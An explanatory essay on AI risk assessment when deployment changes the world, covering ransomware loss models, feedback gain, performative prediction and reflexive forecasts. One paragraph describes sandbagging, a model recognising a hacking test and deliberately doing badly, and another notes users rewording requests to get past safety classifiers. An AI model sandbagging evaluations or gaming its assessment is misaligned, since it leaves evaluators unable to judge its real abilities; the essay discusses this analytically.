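# AI risk assessment when AI changes the world being assessed

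## What it means to hold the world fixed in a risk analysis

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers do it before they release a model, and regulators increasingly ask for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the makers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody has settled what those methods are.

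In most current methods, the analyst varies the AI system but holds its surroundings fixed. These surroundings include the economy, the institutions that make and enforce rules, and people's capacity to check and correct AI systems. This fixed-world analysis is a simplification, and it can go wrong because widely used AI changes its surroundings, which in turn alters how much harm AI can do.

### An estimate of ransomware losses

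In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a company's network, copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated the yearly cost of attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees by gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million of resources. The gangs get in through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The paper assumed 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year.

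The $102 million figure assumes that AI gives attackers no useful help. The team then asked how the numbers would change if the gangs had an AI system that could do every task in two hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists gave a most likely total of about $196 million, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Human experts expected much larger increases in the same scenario. The ratio of the two totals is not a reliable measure of what AI adds, because the $102 million is a plain multiplication and the $196 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. The team calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

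Several things stay constant while the AI improves:

- Firms patch, back up and monitor their systems as they did in the years the data come from. The authors say openly that they left out defenders' reactions, on the ground that attackers probably adopt AI faster.
- The number of gangs can rise because AI makes attacks easier, but it has no link to how often attacks succeed or how well they pay.
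- Victims do not become more stubborn as attacks multiply. The baseline has 30% of them paying.
- The police neither gain nor lose ground.

A calculation with the paper's own numbers shows why the missing link between ransom income and the number of gangs matters. Suppose the share of victims who pay falls from 30% to 15%. Damage per attack drops by only about 10%, from $815,000 to $733,000, because most of it is the cost of recovery. But each gang's ransom income halves, from about $2.1 million a year to just over $1 million. With the number of gangs fixed at 10, estimated losses fall by a tenth. If half the gangs quit because the work no longer paid, losses would fall by more than half.

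### Feedback, its sign and its gain

An analyst sets exogenous quantities from outside the model, while the model determines endogenous quantities in response to the thing under study. The number of gangs is exogenous in the $102 million estimate, but it would be endogenous if it depended on how much attacks pay. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has reason to change behaviour given what everyone else does. In this case, no gang wants to enter or leave the business, and no firm wants to spend more or less on backups. A baseline is the state of the world against which the analyst compares a new AI model, which here is the world without useful AI. Its numbers reflect whatever balance attackers and defenders had reached at the time, and a new technology may upset that balance.

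Feedback occurs when a change provokes a response that alters the original quantity again. The feedback is positive if the response adds to the first change and negative if it offsets that change. Murray and colleagues cite a ransomware case in which companies got better at restoring their systems, and criminals turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it. The companies' improvements reduced the risk, but the criminals' new tactic brought some of it back.

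The feedback gain is the share of an initial change that returns as a further change in the same direction. Say that AI directly adds 10 units of yearly loss (the numbers here are invented). The higher takings attract new gangs, who add 5. Their success attracts others, who add 2.5, and so on. The rounds add up to 20. In general, with a direct effect *d* and a gain *g*, the sum *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … gives

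final effect = direct effect / (1 − gain).

With a gain of −0.5, firms respond to the first 10 units by tightening their defences, which removes 5. Some firms then relax them, which adds back 2.5. The total settles at about 6.7 units.

A gain of 0.5 doubles the direct effect, while a gain of −0.5 reduces it by only a third. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely should therefore expect an average of about 13.3, rather than the original 10. The result rises very steeply as the gain approaches 1, so a gain of 0.8 turns 10 into 50 and a gain of 0.9 turns it into 100. At 1 or above there is no final level, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of victims. If two loops act at once, their gains add, so new gangs at 0.5 and better defences at −0.5 would leave the original 10 unchanged.

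The result also depends on the period assessed. If each round takes a year, an assessment of the first year correctly gives 10, but the figure rises to 17.5 by the third year.

### Where the assumption enters present practice

Many developers use capability thresholds. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test each model for it, and add safeguards if the model reaches the stated level. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself. Setting any threshold also requires a judgement about the world. For example, a certain level of skill at finding software flaws is dangerous if many flaws are unpatched. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too strict as defences improve and too lax as they weaken.

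A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety cases often rest on two premises: a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and evaluators will see weaker precursor capabilities before dangerous ones appear. Both premises are about the model, but the level of capability needed to cause harm depends on what is being protected and by whom. In a safety case, that level is based on the context at the time of writing.

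Quantitative scenario models depend on assumptions about the background at more points, and they make those assumptions explicit, so readers can inspect them. The six-step method of Murray and colleagues, which produced the ransomware figures, is a good example.

| Step | What the analysts do | What deployment could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and method (560 combinations in the cyber example) and keep those that history and plausibility favour | Which attackers, targets and methods exist, and whether past frequency is still a guide |
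| 2. Build each scenario | Split the risk into number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success | All four factors, and the links among them |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Fill in the factors for a world without useful AI, from historical rates, incident reports and expert review | Defences, ransom payments and policing; later, the supply of data on attacks made without AI |
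| 4. Choose indicators | Pick benchmarks whose tasks resemble steps in the attack | The value of a given score to an attacker, though the benchmark itself stays the same |
| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts what each factor would be if a certain task were the hardest that a model could do | The defences the experts have in mind, and so the whole mapping from score to risk |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Draw values at random many times and compute the distribution of yearly loss | Any influence of a later quantity on an earlier one, for which there is no place |

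As a check on the third step, a cybersecurity expert was given twelve probabilities to review, three of which had been falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. So a reviewer can catch a wrong probability about the recent past, but the check could not test whether a correct one would still hold after a year of deployment.

In the fifth step, however, the instructions ask experts to consider whether AI will draw in less skilled attackers and which defensive measures will still work. An expert's estimate may therefore already include some of how the world responds to AI, and readers can't tell from the number how much. Anyone who later adds feedback explicitly risks counting it twice.

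In the sixth step, the estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those it influences and cannot form a loop. Murray and colleagues consider a static network appropriate because the horizon is one year and data are scarce. They concede that they would expect more attackers when the chance of success is higher, and that they do not measure this effect. The limitation is general, as Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defender.

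### Definitions for a world that responds

In their position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) state the problem in a general form. They argue for a change of direction in AI research, using definitions, a proof sketch and examples from other people's studies. They call AI "solipsistic" when developers train and test it as if nobody would react to it.

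They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical picture of an agent acting over time. The world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the transition dynamics *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) give the probability of each next state *s*′. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. In the standard picture *P* does not depend on π. After deployment, people, organisations and other programs see what the system does and adapt, so the system faces new dynamics *P*_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that differ from *P*. Trivedi and colleagues speak of endogenous non-stationarity when deploying a policy changes the dynamics, or the reward that the agent collects, through the adaptations of others. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting difference in performance:

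Gap(π) = *J*_train(π) − *J*_deploy(π),

where *J*_train is the expected total reward under the historical dynamics and *J*_deploy the same total under the dynamics that π brings about. The definitions extend earlier work on performative prediction, which deals with predictive models whose use changes the data.

The gap measures how well a system serves its deployer, which is not the same as risk. The proof sketch concludes that a system can undermine itself by exploiting past patterns too hard, but it assumes that other people's adaptations hurt the deployer. If the deployer is a ransomware gang, those adaptations benefit everyone else. The definitions establish that the world can respond, but not whether the response raises or lowers the risk.

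The paper distinguishes three channels of adaptation. In the behavioural channel, people change what they do and what they can do, as when pilots who rely on autopilot lose flying skill. In the institutional channel, organisations rewrite their rules, as financial regulators have done repeatedly in response to algorithmic trading. In the algorithmic channel, other programs adapt. For example, pricing algorithms that learn against each other have reached prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. A developer can change an AI system in days, while skills, routines and laws take weeks to years to change. These examples are good evidence that the channels exist but weaker evidence about severe risks, because most of them concern everyday skills and ordinary markets.

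### Two neighbouring problems

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Often the shift would have happened without the system, as when the seasons change, and fresh data or broader tests help. When the system itself causes the shift, each new version can cause another, and Trivedi and colleagues argue that broader tests do not solve this problem unless they include parties who react to the system.

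It is hard to tell whether AI or something else caused a change in the world. Survey figures that Murray and colleagues use show the average ransom payment falling from $2 million to $1 million between 2024 and 2025. A fixed-world estimate from 2024 would have missed this drop, but the surveys don't show whether AI contributed to it. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also say that cause and effect are hard to establish because AI capability and attack statistics are both changing.

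A model may also behave differently when someone tests it. It might recognise a test for hacking ability and deliberately do badly, which Barnett and Thiergart discuss as sandbagging. The evaluator then misjudges the model, even if the world stays the same. This differs from feedback, which can spoil an estimate even when the evaluator understands the model perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues would distinguish the two less firmly, since they regard a model that games its evaluation as one more strategic actor. The distinction is still useful in practice, because better ways of drawing out a model's hidden abilities would help against sandbagging but would do nothing about gangs that multiply because crime is profitable.

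### The argument against a fixed world

The case against fixed-world analysis has four premises.

1. The harm an AI system does depends on the background: the economy, institutions and oversight capacity.
2. Deploying AI changes that background.
3. The change comes within the period that the assessment covers.
4. The net change is large enough to matter for the decision at hand.

If all four premises hold and the analyst has not already allowed for the response, the estimate is biased, but the premises don't determine the direction of the bias. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that leaving out interactions among capabilities, attackers and defences can make an estimate too low or too high.

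The first premise is hard to deny, since most of the numbers in the ransomware model come from the background. Examples from all three channels support the second. Whether the third holds varies from case to case. Figures from British cybersecurity and crime agencies, which Murray and colleagues cite, suggest that criminals often have a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, while 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. A one-year estimate leaves ample time for both responses but hardly any for a new law. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least support so far. Supporting it requires knowing the size of the gain, which examples of adaptation do not show. It also concerns the net effect, since large responses in opposite directions can leave the estimate almost unchanged.

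A fixed world is a reasonable simplification when one of these premises clearly fails. The period may be short compared with the time people need to respond. The system may add little to what is already in use, or work in a closed setting. Trivedi and colleagues expect methods that ignore adaptation to remain effective in narrow domains. The gain may also be small. If it is between −0.1 and 0.1, a direct effect of 10 ends up between 9.1 and 11.1. Assuming a fixed world is also safer for comparing options than for estimating total risk. An analyst who ranks two safeguards under the same conditions can often ignore how those conditions will change, provided people would respond to both safeguards in much the same way.

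Adding feedback also makes a model harder to estimate, because each new quantity may depend on all the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters make ten pairs, while ten make forty-five. With poor data, a badly estimated feedback loop can add more error than it removes. The range for AI-assisted ransomware losses, from $30 million to $2.9 billion, spans a factor of nearly 100, while a feedback gain of 0.5 would contribute a factor of two. More experts and better benchmarks could narrow that range without reducing the error from ignoring feedback, so holding the world fixed becomes harder to defend as the rest of the method improves.

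## Predictions that change the data they are judged on

Banks use statistical models to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. If a model rates an applicant as high risk, the bank may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Applicants also learn which factors improve their scores and change their finances accordingly. The bank therefore judges the model on borrowers whom the model has affected, unlike the borrowers it was trained on.

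Performative prediction is prediction by a model whose use changes the data it is later tested on. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) introduced the term in a paper of that title. Their framework deals with a single predictive model and gives exact conditions under which the feedback stabilizes. Trivedi and colleagues later extended the framework to AI agents.

A prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. Some models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A high score brings extra care, which keeps some of those patients at home, so the prediction is self-defeating. Other models predict death. A high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Retraining on the results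 makes the readmission models underestimate the risk to patients who get no extra care. It makes the mortality models overestimate the risk of death, and these models also look more accurate than they are.

### Stable and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model (its parameters) and *z* for one case, such as a borrower's finances and whether the borrower repaid. The loss ℓ(θ; *z*) is the penalty for model θ's error on that case. The risk of a model on a data distribution *D* is its average loss there:

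Risk(θ, *D*) = E[ℓ(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed *D* with a distribution map *D*(θ), the function that gives, for each model deployed, the data that result from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

Performative risk measures prediction error, not harm. Because θ now appears twice, a developer can reduce this risk either by fitting the present data better or by deploying a model that moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call the first learning and the second steering.

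A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ_PS)) over all θ. This is an equilibrium because a bank that refits the model to its newest data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate model is tested on the data its own deployment would produce, so θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

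The bank can check stability with the data it already has, but not optimality, because those data show only how people behave under the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the bank's data don't contradict the model even though a better one may exist.

### When retraining settles down

Developers usually cope with changing data by retraining. In the theory, each new model θ_(k+1) is the best fit to *D*(θ_k), the data that the previous model produced. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns three constants:

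- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. A change of one unit in the parameters moves the data by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift of cases that turns one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how strongly the data pull on the model. A change of one unit in a case alters the gradient of the loss (its slope as the parameters vary) by at most β.
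- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ holds the best fit firmly in place.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and after *k* rounds

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^*k* ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

The proof traces how a change in the model affects the next round of retraining. Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ, which moves the next best fit by at most εβ/γ. So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the feedback gain. When it is below 1, as the condition requires, every round brings the model closer to the stable one.

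If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge, though it may still do so for a particular system. Neural networks break the convexity assumption because their loss has many dips and ridges as the parameters vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data depend on the model's outputs rather than its parameters. This is also more realistic, since borrowers react to decisions and rarely see a model's parameters. The loss then has to be convex only in the outputs, which is a much easier condition to satisfy.

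### A coin that follows its forecast

In the simplest example, a model forecasts the flip of a biased coin from a feature *x*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model puts the chance of heads at 1/2 + θ*x*, and the true chance is 1/2 + μ*x* + εθ*x*. Here μ is the coin's bias regardless of the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

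The best fit to the data from model θ is μ + εθ, where μ is the direct effect and ε is the gain. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on, converging to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.143. In this example β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1.

The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which has its optimum at a different point, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The table splits the loss into the part caused by a wrong forecast and the part caused by the coin's randomness.

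| Model | Forecast for *x* = +1 | True chance | Loss from wrong forecast | Loss from randomness | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (start) | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.1 (first retraining) | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| θ = 0.143 (stable) | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| θ = 0.25 (optimal) | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.006 | 0.219 | 0.225 |

The stable forecast is calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 64.3% happen 64.3% of the time. The optimal forecast overstates the chance, giving 75% for something that happens 67.5% of the time. This overstatement adds 0.006 to the loss, but it also moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the outcome more predictable and reduces the loss by 0.010. The developer therefore gets a lower error with the less accurate probability.

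If the coin moves against the forecast, with ε = −0.5, the optimal forecast understates the coin's bias instead of exaggerating it. The stable point is 0.067 and the optimum is 0.05. The optimal forecast is therefore 55% for something that happens 57.5% of the time. A forecast further from 50% would move the coin closer to even odds and make it harder to predict.

Anyone who wants to know how likely an event is should therefore prefer the stable model to the optimal one, and should be wary of ranking risk forecasters by error alone if those forecasters can influence the outcome. Calibration isn't enough either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to make accurate predictions, however people respond to them, but also that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

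### Retraining that fails, or settles in a bad place

In the coin example, retraining can produce larger and larger changes when ε is too large. With ε = 1.2, retraining gives 0.1, 0.22, 0.364 and so on, and the bias grows until the true chance reaches its ceiling of 1. With ε = −1.2, the sequence is 0.1, −0.02, 0.124, −0.049, and the swings get wider.

When a decision depends on a sharp cut-off, there may be no stable model. In an invented example, a hospital gives extra care to any group of patients whose predicted return rate is at least 30%. Without that care 40% return, and with it 20% do. A forecast of 40% triggers the care, so 20% return. The hospital retrains the model, the forecast drops to 20%, the care stops, and 40% return again. No forecast comes true, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. The theorem doesn't apply because a tiny change in the forecast, from 29.9%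 to 30.1%, halves the return rate in the data. Fybish and Susnjak list this kind of oscillation among the known risks of retraining.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. This happens in the coin example if μ = 0 and ε = 0.6. Retraining then leads to θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for everyone, with a loss of 0.25. Any other value of θ would give a lower loss. If the developer forecast heads with certainty for *x* = +1 and tails for *x* = −1, the coin would match the forecast 80% of the time and the loss would drop to 0.20.

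The stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. But two models with similar parameters may still treat people differently.

### Performative power

A traffic app with millions of users can jam a side road by recommending it, while an app with a hundred users can't. So ε depends partly on who deploys the model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this influence as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data through its choice of model:

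*P* = max over actions *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s current data, *z_f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist is the distance measure the investigator chooses. For a video platform, dist could be the change in hours viewers spend on a certain kind of video. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's aims or how its market works. The measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on *P*.

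Hardt and colleagues show that *P* limits what a firm can gain by steering. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit the present data, much as a small trader has to accept the market price. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, because people will go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them to meet its model's criteria. A firm has more power if it can tailor decisions to individuals. Outside options reduce that power, which falls to zero with as few as two firms offering interchangeable services.

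Real markets are less simple, and online search is one example. In an online experiment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that consistently moving the top search result down can distort up to 66% of its traffic. Their thought experiment supposes that Google supplies 80% of a site's search visitors, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that neither a strong effect on users nor a large market share is enough by itself.

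Performative power is less informative about severe risks because it is an average. If an AI system leads one user in a million to attempt something catastrophic and doesn't affect the others, *P* barely changes. An analyst could choose a distance that gives that user enormous weight, but would have to know in advance which change to look for.

### Delay, several models and an unknown map

The basic framework assumes that people respond fully to each new model and that earlier models have no lasting effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to relax these assumptions. Drivers may respond to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may need years to work out what a bank looks for in an applicant. Researchers model slow responses with a transition map, which gives the next data distribution from the current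 model and the previous distribution. In one version, a fixed share of people respond in each period and the rest stay as they were.

If the coin moves only halfway to its full response in each round, retraining gives 0.1, 0.115, 0.125 and 0.131 instead of 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.142. The stable point is still 0.143. An assessor who measures the response after one round sees only part of it, and may conclude that the world is nearly fixed.

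Several models may also act on the same people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe studies in which banks compete for the same customers, or in which each bank has its own customers, who also watch what other banks do. Retraining still converges under some conditions, but one of these studies also finds conditions that lead to chaos. Fybish and Susnjak report that small changes in what competing models do can cause large changes in the data.

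Testing models one at a time can be misleading, as the coin example shows. Suppose four forecasters each move the coin by 0.3 times their own θ. Any one of them alone would satisfy the theorem's condition, but together they produce a gain of 1.2, and repeated retraining diverges. If the four instead divided a fixed audience, the total gain would stay at 0.3, so adding AI models increases feedback only when it increases their total influence.

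All these calculations assume that the distribution map is known, but in practice almost nobody knows it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a paper on detecting model-caused changes in data, treats the map as unknown in most cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a map by deploying a series of models in the real world and collecting the data each one produced. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models tried. Most experiments instead take a real dataset, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people respond. These experiments can show that an algorithm works if people follow the rule, but not how strongly people respond to any actual model.

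The best evidence comes from cases where a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it is about. Schools in Wisconsin use an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out, and researchers have used its records to test whether the predictions change pupils' outcomes. Even in such cases, the records of a single model may not reveal its effect. If every pupil with the same history gets the same score, nobody can tell whether the history or the score affected the outcome. Some randomness in the scores would solve this. Keeping one group outside the model's influence would also help, but Fybish and Susnjak point out the ethical problem of denying care to patients whom a model has marked as high-risk.

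A developer who keeps good records can estimate the gain and the stable point without knowing the full map. In the coin example, successive retrainings change θ by 0.1, 0.03 and 0.009. Each change is 0.3 times the last, so the gain is 0.3, and extending the series gives the stable point of 0.143. The same method works with the delayed responses, where each of the later changes is 0.65 times the last. The method fails if the gain changes along the way or if outside events also move the data, and both are likely with AI.

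### How well the framework fits AI risk assessment

Safety classifiers, which check requests to an AI system, or its answers, and block the dangerous ones, are a natural application. People who want forbidden help reword their requests until some get through, so the requests a classifier receives depend on the classifier. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that fool a classifier, already define a distribution map, because attackers design them against a particular model. The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs, which is a form of repeated retraining. A developer can then ask whether the cycle of attack and retraining will settle, and whether the resulting classifier will work well.

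Repeated retraining may not settle on a stable model. One common model of how people respond to predictions assumes that everyone changes their data in whatever way serves them best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that under this assumption, stable points can vanish as soon as some share of people do not respond strategically. Safety filters face this mix, since most users never try to get round them. Models that include some randomness in people's responses are less prone to this problem.

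Even if a filter is stable and accurate, the developer's data may not show how much harm remains. Suppose people send an AI system 1,000 dangerous requests a month, all of which succeed without a filter. The developer then deploys a filter that catches 90% of such requests. After that, 800 of the requests stop coming, and the filter misses 20 of the remaining 200. If the people who would have sent the 800 gave up, only 20 dangerous requests a month succeed. If they moved to another AI system with no filter, 820 still succeed. The developer's data are the same in both cases, so an assessor needs other data to tell deterrence from displacement.

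A company might score accounts for likely misuse and restrict those with high scores. As with the hospital patients, successful restrictions make the accounts look safer than they would be if left alone, so a score retrained on the resulting data will underestimate their risk. The company can correct for this if it records each score and its response, and if some of its decisions were random enough to compare similar accounts that were and weren't restricted.

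The framework fits a general-purpose AI agent much more loosely, because the agent writes software, sends messages and makes purchases rather than making a single prediction that can be compared with an outcome. Mandal and colleagues have extended the framework to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the way the world moves from one state to the next. They prove that retraining converges if those changes are small enough relative to the change in policy. The extended framework is mathematically close to the definitions of Trivedi and colleagues, but it still requires a list of possible states and a limit on how sharply the world responds.

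That limit is the weak point. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of learning from people who adapt, notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response and does not model what people want. The smoothness assumption works for credit scores, because a slightly different score leads most borrowers to make slightly different choices. But an agent may make a new kind of behaviour worthwhile, just as companies' better recovery from encryption attacks made data theft worthwhile for ransomware gangs. A distribution map for encryption attacks would show fewer of them but would omit data theft, unless the analyst had thought of it beforehand. The Lucas critique is a related objection in economics, that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold when the policy changes.

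Hardt and Mendler-Dünner concede a similar gap. Their framework doesn't capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories. Kehrenberg and colleagues worry that the definition is too broad, since it covers many situations that call for other methods. For instance, they would not want an election forecast to include a model of voters' reactions, even if that made it more accurate, because the public should be able to audit the forecast.

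*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) raises the more radical objection that all applied machine learning changes the world it describes, so institutions should stay continuously involved rather than seek an equilibrium. This goes too far for a spam filter or a credit score, where a stable model is often achievable and worth having. It is more persuasive for general-purpose AI. The coin needs three rounds of retraining to get within 3% of its stable point. If each round of human response takes a year and a new generation of agents arrives every few months, the stable point keeps moving before anyone reaches it. An assessor then needs to know how people are responding now and how fast, which a staged release can help reveal.

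## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

Reflexive forecasts are published forecasts that affect the events they forecast. Some are self-fulfilling. When a central bank forecasts a recession, for example, households may save more and firms may invest less, which makes a recession more likely. Others are self-defeating, such as a forecast of a severe epidemic that may lead people to stay at home, making a severe epidemic less likely. These effects are harder to study than those of a bank's credit model, which the bank can measure across thousands of borrowers. A forecast of a recession or an AI catastrophe concerns a single event and works through the people who read it, so there is much less evidence about its effects.

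Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who believe a forecast will act on it and so make it false. He compared the problem to the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man plans his route by guessing what the other expects.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) deals with the opposite case. Merton's example is an imaginary American bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that comes true because people act on it. He warned of a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along. He mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote,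 under the name "suicidal prophecy".

### Whether an accurate public forecast exists

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow. Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *f*(*p*) its true chance once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. At *p* = 0 the true chance can't be below the forecast, and at *p* = 1 it can't be above it. So if the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the two must be equal for some value of *p*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

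Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a forecast of *p* makes an event's true chance 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who tells nobody can correctly put the chance at 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, people take precautions and the chance drops to 30%. If the forecaster then publishes 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. The only accurate public forecast is 40%. The feedback gain is −0.5, and the formula for the final effect gives the same answer, 0.6/(1 + 0.5) = 0.4. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could still approach 40% by publishing each new estimate in turn (60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5%, 41.25% and so on), provided people have time to respond to each one before the event.

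The proofs show that an accurate forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this requires knowing how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. If people respond only half as strongly as in the example, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.25*p* and the accurate forecast rises to 48%. A forecaster who expected full belief and published 40% would see a true chance of 50%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds, however, that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

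There can also be more than one accurate forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If the newspaper starts at 59% and keeps updating, its forecasts drift down to 10%, but if it starts at 61%, they drift up to 90%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

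Palacio-Vera connects such cases to how people react to each other. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when no private forecast could be, because people use the public forecast to decide what to do.

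### When the response jumps

Governments often do nothing until a risk passes some threshold. Suppose a government acts only if the published probability is at least 50%, and acting cuts the true chance from 60% to 20%. As with the hospital's 30% cut-off, no published forecast can be accurate. A forecast below 50% is too low because the chance stays at 60%, and a forecast of 50% or more is too high because the chance drops to 20%. The 1954 proofs don't apply because they assume that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, and here it jumps at 50%.

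Perdomo shows that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. In the government example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% about three-quarters of the time and 50% the rest. The event would then happen 60% of the time after the lower forecast and 20% after the higher one, so it would happen about 50% of the time overall, matching the average forecast.

The forecaster doesn't need to know about the threshold. In each round, the procedure Perdomo uses weights the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to those made in similar circumstances, and picks a new forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After many rounds, the final predictor makes each forecast using a randomly chosen rule from the earlier rounds. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, however sharply people respond to the forecasts.

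The guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Anyone who separated the 49.9% forecasts from the 50% ones would find that both were badly wrong. The method also needs many comparable events, which exist for school dropouts but not for AI catastrophes. And a government that learned of the randomising might move its threshold.

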